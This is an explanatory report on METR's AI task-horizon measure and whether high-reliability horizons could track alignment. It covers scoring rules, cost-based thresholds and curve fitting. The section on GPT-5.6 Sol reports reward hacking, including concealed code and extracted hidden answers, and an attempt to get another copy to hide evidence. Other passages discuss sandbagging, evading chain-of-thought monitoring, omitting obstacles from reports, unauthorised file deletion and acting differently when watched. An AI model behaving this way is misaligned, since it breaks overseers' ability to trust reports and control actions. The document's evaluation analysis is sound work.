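# High-reliability task horizons as a measure of AI alignment

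## What a task horizon is, and why someone might read it as a measure of alignment

A task horizon, also called a time horizon, measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent is a language model combined with software (a "scaffold") that gives it tools, such as a command line, and lets it work through many steps on its own. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed in half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The same agent has different horizons at other success rates. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, is shorter.

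The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and publishes its current results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and they credit the underlying idea to the researcher Richard Ngo. They wanted a single scale for very weak and very strong models. An ordinary benchmark gives the percentage of questions a model gets right, and strong models soon get nearly all of them right. A scale based on how long tasks take people covers a wider range. GPT-2 (2019) has a 50 percent horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) has one of about 110 minutes. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the main attraction is that people can grasp the unit. Measures of capability also have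 a practical use, since many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to what their models can do.

### How METR builds a horizon

Measuring a task horizon starts with a set of tasks. METR's first suite, TH1.0, had 170. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours, and the remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies to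 run on a graphics chip, aiming for a thirtyfold speedup.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The tasks in TH1.0 and TH1.1 are mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR designs them so that someone new to the project can do them and a program can check the result.

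METR then assigns each task a human time. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Where METR has no reliable attempts, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 have measured times, so the human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates.

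The professionals know their trade but not the project, so they can take much longer than someone who knows both. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. The averages also leave out failed attempts. In the founding study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so the human baseline is itself far from 99 percent reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for the failed attempts would raise the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

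Next the agents attempt the same tasks. METR now runs each agent six times on every task (Kwa and colleagues used eight) and limits the time and the amount of text for each run. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a score, and METR counts those runs as passes if the score reaches a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and re-score them.

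AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. In the founding study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's passes and failures, and the agent's 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. The smooth curve is an approximation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a horizon can grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the general pattern also appears in ordinary work. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its own research, estimates that agents complete 46 percent of tasks that need two to four hours of human work and 35 percent of those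 that need four to eight.

### Reading a horizon

METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays these figures from METR's report on the model. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent shortens the same agent's horizon by a factor of about 5.5. This factor, the 50 percent horizon divided by the 80 percent horizon, is the gap ratio.

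These figures come from TH1.0 and are less exact than they look. On TH1.1, METR estimated GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier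 attempts can understand. But a person who leaves an agent unattended may well give it a thousand one-hour jobs, and if its 50 percent horizon is one hour, roughly half of them would go wrong.

A horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar growth in other fields, but at very different absolute levels. Horizons for work inside AI companies can be far shorter than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data from 2026 to estimate an 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark results to current models are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten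 times faster than METR's contractors, which leaves a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. Using 18, the top of METR's own range, would leave a factor of only about two.

METR plots horizons against the models' release dates to show the trend. The doubling time is how long it takes the best agents' horizon to double. If the horizon is one hour today and the doubling time is six months, the horizon will be four hours in a year and sixteen hours in two. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and later data point to a faster pace.

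Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every agent's horizon would be too long by that factor, and the rate of growth would not change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, raises a more basic objection. It argues that no measure of AI capability has even steps, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, so one doubling may be a much bigger improvement than the next. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is an example. A measure of alignment in the same units would have the same problem.

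### From capability to alignment

An agent is capable of a task if it can do what the task requires. It is aligned to the extent that it tries to do what its principals want, within the limits they set. Its principals are those it acts for, such as the company that deploys it and the user who gives it a job. People use "alignment" in several senses, and this report uses this one because it distinguishes trying from succeeding.

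Two agents could fail the eight-hour trading-tool task from earlier for different reasons. One might be unable to write good enough code for a graphics chip and hand in a program that is too slow. Another might be able to write the code but tamper with the speed test instead, although its instructions forbid this. The first agent falls short in capability and the second in alignment, but if a reviewer catches the tampering, both runs count as failures in the data.

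Regulators and company boards can see on a chart, in units they understand, how quickly AI agents are moving on to longer tasks, but no comparable measure in common use shows whether the agents should be trusted with those tasks. A horizon at a high success rate is a possible measure, and most of the method already exists, since one would use the same kind of tasks and runs and read the curve at 95 or 99 percent. METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 percent but not at 99, which would require many more tasks, and it expects the trend at higher levels to look similar. Even if someone could measure a 99 percent horizon well, it would still be unclear whether it tracked the kind of reliability that alignment is about or only capability at a higher success rate.

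The case for the measure is based on the reliability that unattended work requires. Someone who gives an agent fifty jobs a day and checks none of them can expect 25 failures a day at 50 percent success, ten at 80 percent, and one every other day at 99 percent. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that a graph with a 50 percent bar does not address reliable performance at all. A high bar would address it and would also leave little room for misconduct, provided that the scoring catches misconduct and counts it as failure. An agent that passes 99 runs in 100 can then have gone against its principals' wishes in at most one. Long tasks also seem the right ones to test. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes many failures to difficulty stringing actions together, more than to a lack of skill at single steps, and every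 extra step is another chance to depart from the instructions.

A high-reliability task horizon may not measure alignment, because most failures may be due to inability. Kwa and colleagues sorted 63 failed runs by cause, 31 from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 most often repeated an action that had already failed (12 runs), and o1 most often abandoned the task too early (16 runs). Poor planning, a bad choice of tool or faulty reasoning accounted for 23 of the 63 failures, and GPT-4 gave up too early in another 8. This pattern looks much more like inability than like agents working against the people who set the tasks. If failures near the 99 percent level have the same causes, a rising 99 percent horizon would reflect growing skill, and it could keep rising without any change in what agents try to do. However, the sample is small, both models are old, and a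 very reliable agent's rare failures may have different causes from a weak agent's frequent ones. Even the 16 runs that o1 abandoned are hard to classify, because an agent that stops early may have been unable to continue or may not have tried.

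## Deciding what counts as a failure

METR counted the 16 runs that o1 abandoned as failures, whatever the reason. Every horizon is calculated from scores like these, so the scoring rule comes before any statistics. The rule makes little difference for an agent that never cheats, but it can decide the result for one that cheats often.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of about the same length. It solves four honestly, fails two, and passes the other four by copying the answers from a file it was told to leave alone. If cheating counts as failure, the agent's success rate is 40 percent. If the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, the rate is four out of six, or 67 percent. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent. Depending on the rule, this task length is beyond the agent's 50 percent horizon, within it, or at its 80 percent horizon.

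### How a run can end

An attempt at METR's one-hour data-conversion task, where the agent has to work out the rules from examples, could end in at least eight ways.

| Outcome | Example | Pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | The agent works out the rules and writes a script that applies them | Pass |
| Inability | The agent cannot work out one of the rules | Fail |
| Carelessness | The agent knows the rules but leaves in an error that one trial run would have exposed | Fail |
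| Misread instructions | The agent writes a good script for the reverse conversion | Fail |
| Success by cheating | The agent finds the expected output and has the script print it | Pass |
| Success with a violation | The agent writes a good script but deletes someone else's files to make room for it | Pass |
| Deliberate underperformance | The agent could write the script but hands in a faulty one on purpose | Fail |
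| Fault in the task or its infrastructure | The server crashes, or the scoring program rejects a correct script | Usually fail |

A pass/fail score sorts these eight outcomes into only two groups, so separating them further takes other evidence. Repeated attempts help to distinguish inability from carelessness, because an agent without the necessary skill should fail almost every time and a careless one only sometimes. The transcript, which records what the agent wrote and did, can reveal a misread instruction, a copied answer or a deleted file. It can also show whether a rule-breaking step produced the passing score. If it did, the run is no evidence that the agent can do the task, but an agent that deletes someone's files and then writes a good script has still shown that it can write the script.

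Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the hardest outcome to identify, because a model that carefully imitates inability gets the same score as one that is unable, and may leave a similar transcript. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi discusses a slight drop in scores on some biological tests of OpenAI's newer models and raises the possibility of sandbagging, mostly as a general worry. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which the post quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The scores alone cannot rule out that the model underperformed on purpose, but signs that it recognised tests aren't evidence that it did.

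Faults in a test can raise or lower a score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had GPT-6 Astra attack a simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the model succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while an unrelated infrastructure problem cut another run short. The success rate is 100 percent if the interrupted run is left out and 92 percent if it counts as a failure. If the required rate were 95 percent, the model would pass only if that run were left out. A setup error in the same test gave the model more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, which may have made every run easier.

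Faults are common even in tasks that specialists have checked. When METR (2026) announced TH1.1, it reported removing 15 of the original 170 tasks and revising another 53, though for 13 of those 53 it changed only the human times. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to pass by cheating. Such faults matter more at higher success rates, and METR cites sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it does not publish a 99 percent horizon.

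### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts cheating as failure. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. An evaluation includes about a thousand runs, and those that aren't flagged keep their original scores. METR also checks that the model had a large enough token budget, since an agent that runs out of tokens can look like one that lacks the skill.

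In June 2026 this procedure failed on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested before release. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model reasons in before it acts.

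Sol's 50 percent horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. It was 71 hours when the cheating runs were discarded, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success, for which METR gave no interval. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* ranks Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol would be far ahead of both at 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

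METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. All of them depend on which runs the reviewers identified as cheating. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range the suite can measure. METR already regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR did conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

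The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, because a run that ends in cheating has not delivered the work. It may be too low as an estimate of ability, since Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly. Discarding the cheating runs is accurate only if they would otherwise have gone as well as the rest. An agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have failed many of them, so discarding them would make its horizon too long.

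METR published no 80 percent horizon for Sol, so the effect at that level is unknown, but counting cheating as failure generally matters more as the required success rate rises. An agent that cheats in 5 percent of its runs at every task length can succeed honestly in at most 95 percent of them, so it has no 99 percent horizon, however skilled it is. Counting the same cheating as failure might hardly change its 50 percent horizon.

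METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the task instructions can also affect the cheating rate. If a clearer prohibition had stopped some of the cheating, Sol might have solved more tasks honestly and scored higher under the same rule.

A model that hides its cheating better would also get a longer horizon, because undetected cheating counts as success. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was still fairly open, and said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

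### Automatic scoring and human judgement

Even when an agent passes a task without cheating, its work may be unusable. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring reduces the need for judgement and makes the tasks less open-ended, and that few of its tasks penalise mistakes. An agent can often make a mistake that would be serious in real work and still pass.

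METR has twice compared automatic scores with human judgement of the same work. In the earlier study, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that even these needed 26 minutes more work on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had problems with documentation or formatting. A researcher at METR cautioned that the study was small and that readers shouldn't take its absolute numbers too seriously.

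The newer study, from March 2026, is larger and uses better judges. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three open-source projects. They reviewed 296 code changes by five models, covering 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether a change fixes a real software problem. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, to see how consistent the maintainers' decisions were. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

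The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human changes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. A model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

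Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem at all, although they had passed the tests. The tests rarely rejected a good solution. METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. Automatic scoring of this kind therefore mostly makes agents look better than they are.

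The effect on the growth trend is less certain. The models' adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when graded by maintainers than when graded by tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. If the gap is widening, horizons based on automatic scores exaggerate the growth in usable work, but this study is only weak evidence that it is.

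The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

Evidence on newer models is similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For its November 2026 update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

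Inconsistent human judgement makes high success rates hard to measure. If maintainers accept only 68 percent of the human changes that their own projects once accepted, the people who wrote those changes would not reach 80 percent either, let alone 99 percent. METR's adjustment makes the comparison with people fairer, but a score of 100 percent then means only that maintainers accept the agent's work as often as the human work. Measuring a 99 percent horizon by human judgement therefore requires a standard that reviewers apply almost identically every time.

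Judging the result more strictly also reveals little about the agent's conduct, because a maintainer who reads the finished code may not be able to tell how the agent produced it. In the 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original human solution online, and METR had to look through the runs to find and exclude these cases. A reviewer who saw only the code might have considered it excellent.

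### A scoring sheet with separate columns

An evaluator can keep results and conduct apart by giving every run two marks. One records whether the agent's own work met the standard for the task. The other records whether there was a violation, meaning an action that the agent was not authorised to take or that its instructions ruled out, whether or not it completed the task. The eight outcomes would then look like this:

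| How the run ended | Task outcome | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | Done | No |
| Inability | Not done | No, unless the agent also broke a rule |
| Carelessness | Not done | No, unless the agent also broke a rule |
| Misread instructions | Not done | No, unless the agent also broke a rule |
| Success by cheating | Not done | Yes, or unclear if no instruction covers it |
| Success with a violation | Done | Yes |
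| Deliberate underperformance | Not done | Yes, if there is evidence of it |
| Fault in the task or its infrastructure | Void | Recorded as in any other run |

The violation column records what the agent did, whatever its motive. An agent that carelessly deletes a folder it had no permission to touch has still committed a violation. Evaluators need the "unclear" mark because instructions never cover everything. For example, thezvi relays OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Whether such an omission is a violation depends on what the instructions required the agent to report, so the evaluator should settle this before the runs begin. The evaluator should also decide in advance what voids a run, because someone who looks for faults only after disappointing results will void too many failures and too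 few passes.

The sheet should also keep the scoring program's original result so that others can apply a different rule to the same runs, as METR did with Sol. The task column gives an ordinary horizon. With enough runs, the violation column could give a violation-free horizon, which is the task length, measured in human time, up to which the probability of a run with no violations stays above a stated level.

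Merging the columns hides differences that matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent. Suppose agents A, B and C each attempt 100 tasks and complete 80 without breaking any rules. Agent A fails the other 20 but breaks no rules. Agent B completes the other 20 but breaks a rule each time. Agent C fails the other 20, and in ten of them it deletes files it had no permission to touch.

If every violation counts as a failure, all three agents have a success rate of 80 percent. If only the task outcome counts, B rises to 100 percent, and A and C stay at 80. A committed no violations, B committed them in 20 percent of its runs and C in 10 percent, but neither success rate measures this. Agent C's deletions are the easiest to miss because METR's definition of cheating covers only behaviour that improves the result, and a reviewer looking for undeserved passes has no reason to open a failed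 run.

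## Choosing the success threshold

After scoring every run, an evaluator has to choose the success rate at which to read the horizon. The right choice depends on how the result will be used. Tracking the growth of AI capability requires a success rate whose horizon can be estimated from a modest number of tasks. If the result will help someone decide whether to leave an agent unattended, the success rate should reflect how much harm the agent's failures could do.

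### Why METR reports 50 and 80 percent

Kwa and colleagues made 50 percent their main threshold because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. The fitted curve is steepest there, so a small error in the measured success rate moves the horizon least. The choice also suits their main interest, the long-run growth rate, which METR's (2026) note on the method's limitations ranks above the exact horizon of any one model. The note, written by one of the founding study's main authors, calls the 80 percent horizon something of an afterthought, included as a robustness check. In the founding study, the doubling time was 212 days at 50 percent and 213 days at 80 percent, so the threshold made almost no difference to the trend.

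A 99 percent horizon is much harder to measure, partly because it takes far more tasks. METR points out that the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. And if 2 percent of the tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent scores 98 percent, and its estimated 99 percent horizon is zero. METR expects that the 99 percent trend would look similar, but it bases this on only two thresholds and acknowledges in its note that they are not fully independent estimates.

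Marcus criticized the 50 percent threshold in May 2026, after METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours. Some commentators concluded that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50 percent, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of headroom at 80 percent and even more at 95. Naam reads the 80 percent horizon off METR's chart as 4 hours, well within the suite's range, which supports Marcus's point. Marcus added that without data at 95 or 99 percent, nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

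METR accepts in its note that some critical tasks with hard-to-verify results need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. The two sides disagree about the trend at high success rates, which neither has measured.

A low success rate can be enough for work in which failures have minor consequences. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by Adams argues that most tasks in AI research don't require much reliability, because many experiments fail anyway and a few matter far more than the rest. The commenter is guessing at how often experiments fail, but the argument shows why one threshold cannot suit every kind of work.

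### Deriving a threshold from costs

Suppose someone delegates a task to an agent with success rate *p*. Checking the result costs *c* hours of work, and a failure that nobody catches costs *L* hours more than one caught at once. Assume for now that a check catches every failure. Checking then costs *c* on every run, and not checking costs *L* on a share 1 − *p* of the runs, or (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Leaving the work unchecked is better when

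(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. With a check that takes 30 minutes, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Example | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Someone has to redo a rough draft | 50 percent |
| 2.5 hours | A faulty script holds up a colleague for an afternoon | 80 percent |
| 10 hours | A wrong figure forces a team to repeat an analysis | 95 percent |
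| 50 hours | A corrupted database takes over a week to rebuild | 99 percent |

A 50 percent horizon suits unchecked work only if a failure loses no more than twice the time a check takes. The 98 percent threshold in METR's note corresponds to a failure that loses 25 hours.

OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. By the same rule, skipping a 30-minute check on these tasks saves time on average only if a missed failure wastes less than 56 minutes. The kind of work matters even more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The limit is therefore about 2 hours 23 minutes for monitoring and 40 minutes for code. A bug in code that many other people depend on could easily waste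 more than 40 minutes.

Failures may take longer to fix as agents improve. METR's note predicts that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If an agent's failure rate falls from 10 to 5 percent but each failure takes 10 hours to fix instead of 5, the average loss is still half an hour per run, and the case for leaving the agent unchecked is no stronger.

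Oddly, the rule sets a lower required success rate for work that takes longer to check, whereas METR's note recommends a higher one. This happens because the rule compares two ways of using an agent and omits the option of having a person do the work. If that takes *h* hours and the person makes no mistakes, unchecked delegation is better than doing the work by hand only when *p* > 1 − *h*/*L*. For a two-hour task where a failure would lose 100 hours, the threshold is 98 percent. An agent should meet both this condition and the original rule before anyone leaves its work unchecked.

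### Work that depends on many steps

A success rate that is high enough for one task may be far too low for a series of tasks that must all succeed. If the tasks are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A series of 100 tasks succeeds only 37 percent of the time if each task has a 99 percent success rate, and 0.6 percent of the time if each has a 95 percent rate. For the whole series to succeed 95 percent of the time, each task must succeed about 99.95 percent of the time.

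An agent's horizon describes its chances of success on individual jobs, so someone who plans to chain separate jobs should first decide what success rate the whole chain needs, then calculate the threshold for each job from that.

The calculation is wrong when the steps are not independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands the project in one chain out of a hundred, gets every step of that chain wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its success rate on each step is still 99 percent, but 99 percent of its chains succeed instead of 37 percent. Failures with a shared cause often fall in the same chain like this, which makes chains more reliable than the formula predicts. METR's curve fitting makes a similar assumption, that runs are independent once we know how long the task takes a human, which Fithian calls "certainly wrong".

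An agent that runs its program at step 40 may also find and repair a mistake from step 12, so a failed step need not ruin the chain. In other cases the formula is too optimistic. Late steps can be harder than the same steps done alone because the agent has more earlier work to keep track of. A success rate measured on isolated steps would then be too high for the chain.

### A threshold that follows human reliability

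The comparison with doing the work by hand assumed that the person makes no mistakes. If the person succeeds with probability *q*, and a failure causes the same loss whoever is responsible, unchecked delegation is better when *p* > *q* − *h*/*L*. In the earlier example, if the person succeeds 90 percent of the time, the agent's threshold falls from 98 to 88 percent. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to human performance as tasks get longer.

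*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 reanalysis on LessWrong, therefore replaces the fixed threshold with human performance. It fits one curve to the successes and failures of METR's human participants and another to those of each agent. The agent's human-relative horizon is the task length at which the two curves cross and the people become more reliable than the agent.

Both curves become straight lines if one plots the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) against the logarithm of human time. If such a line has intercept α and falls with slope β, the agent's line crosses the human one where

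log₂(human time) = (α_agent − α_human) / (β_agent − β_human).

In METR's data, people's success rate falls to 50 percent on tasks that are 98 minutes long. GPT-5's falls to 50 percent at 137 minutes, so it is already ahead by the usual measure. But its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The curves cross at 269 minutes, and people do better on tasks longer than that.

Measured this way, the best agents' horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The formula divides by the difference between the agent and human slopes, so the horizon grows without limit as an agent's slope approaches the human one. The faster doubling therefore does not mean that agents were gaining skill more than three times as fast. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,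 with a slope of 0.58, and one of 444 billion minutes (over 800,000 years) for Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40. The human slope is 0.38. The paper's author warns against taking the second horizon literally, since tiny errors in either slope would change it enormously and both the agent and human success rates are close to zero at such lengths.

The human data are the main weakness of the measure. METR has played down its participants' success rates because it thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. It adds in its note that they often failed for irrelevant reasons, and that top engineers would be faster. Telling people to hurry is also a poor way to measure how reliable careful people are. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger participants may also have attempted the harder tasks, in which case the human curve would describe weaker people on short tasks and stronger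 people on long ones. METR's published data are not enough to tell whether this happened.

The reanalysis tests how much this matters by assuming a higher human success rate. METR's human curve gives people a 22 percent chance of success at 16 hours. If the true figure were 50 percent, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The projected date at which agents overtake people at every task length changes less, moving from September 2026 to December if people succeed half the time at 16 hours, and to April 2027 if they succeed 80 percent of the time. These dates depend on a growth curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and the reanalysis cautions that the statistical support for that curve changes with the choice of models.

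A human-relative threshold still makes sense for someone replacing a person with an agent, provided that the human curve comes from skilled people with good reason to succeed. For alignment, the comparison would need to include how often people break the rules on the same tasks, which a success rate does not measure.

### Where the cost rule fails for alignment

The cost rule treats all failures as equally harmful, but a violation can do far more harm than an ordinary failure. Suppose the loss is 2.5 hours for an ordinary failure and 500 hours for a violation, and a check takes 30 minutes. One agent fails in 18 percent of its runs and never commits a violation. Its average loss is 0.45 hours per run, less than the time a check takes, so its work is better left unchecked. Another agent has ordinary failures in only 4 percent of its runs but commits a violation in another 0.1 percent. It loses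 an average of 0.1 hours per run to ordinary failures and 0.5 hours to violations, so its work needs checking. No single success threshold would sort the two correctly, because the agent with the much higher success rate also has the larger average loss. An evaluator who records violations separately can assign a different loss to each kind of failure.

The harm from some violations cannot sensibly be measured in hours of work. If an agent publishes private medical records, no amount of work makes them private again. If each such failure were counted as 500,000 hours, for example, the rule would require a success rate of 99.9999 percent, which no practical number of test runs could confirm. The rule also assumes that a check prevents the loss, which is true for an irreversible action only if the check comes before the agent acts.

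A check may miss some failures. If it catches only a share *d* of them, skipping it is better when *p* > 1 − *c*/(*dL*). With a 30-minute check and a 50-hour failure, the threshold is 99 percent if the check catches every failure and 90 percent if it catches one in ten. The threshold falls because the check is less useful, although the agent is no safer. At 90 percent success, the average loss is five hours per run with or without the check, and it may be better not to use the agent at all. An agent that conceals its violations, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its hidden code, lowers *d* by an amount that the person applying the rule may not know.

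The rule also relies on an agent's success rate being the same whether or not anyone is watching. If an agent behaves well when it recognises a test but breaks the rules in 2 percent of unattended runs, an evaluator might measure a success rate of 99.5 percent. That would meet the threshold for a 50-hour failure, even though the agent's success rate when unattended, at most 98 percent, is too low.

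## Reading an 80, 95 or 99 percent horizon off a fitted curve

METR has never published a 99 percent horizon, but anyone can use two published numbers to calculate one from the curve that METR fits to an agent's results. The result depends heavily on the curve's shape at high success rates, which METR's data barely test. A reasonable change to that shape can make the 99 percent horizon ten times longer or shorter.

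### METR's formula

METR's model gives an agent's probability of success *p* on a task as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and the slope β sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so the agent succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*. Kwa and colleagues adapted the model from item response theory, which test designers use to jointly estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each exam question. METR bases a task's difficulty on its human time instead of estimating it from the agents' results.

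The model is easier to use when it is written in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β.

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

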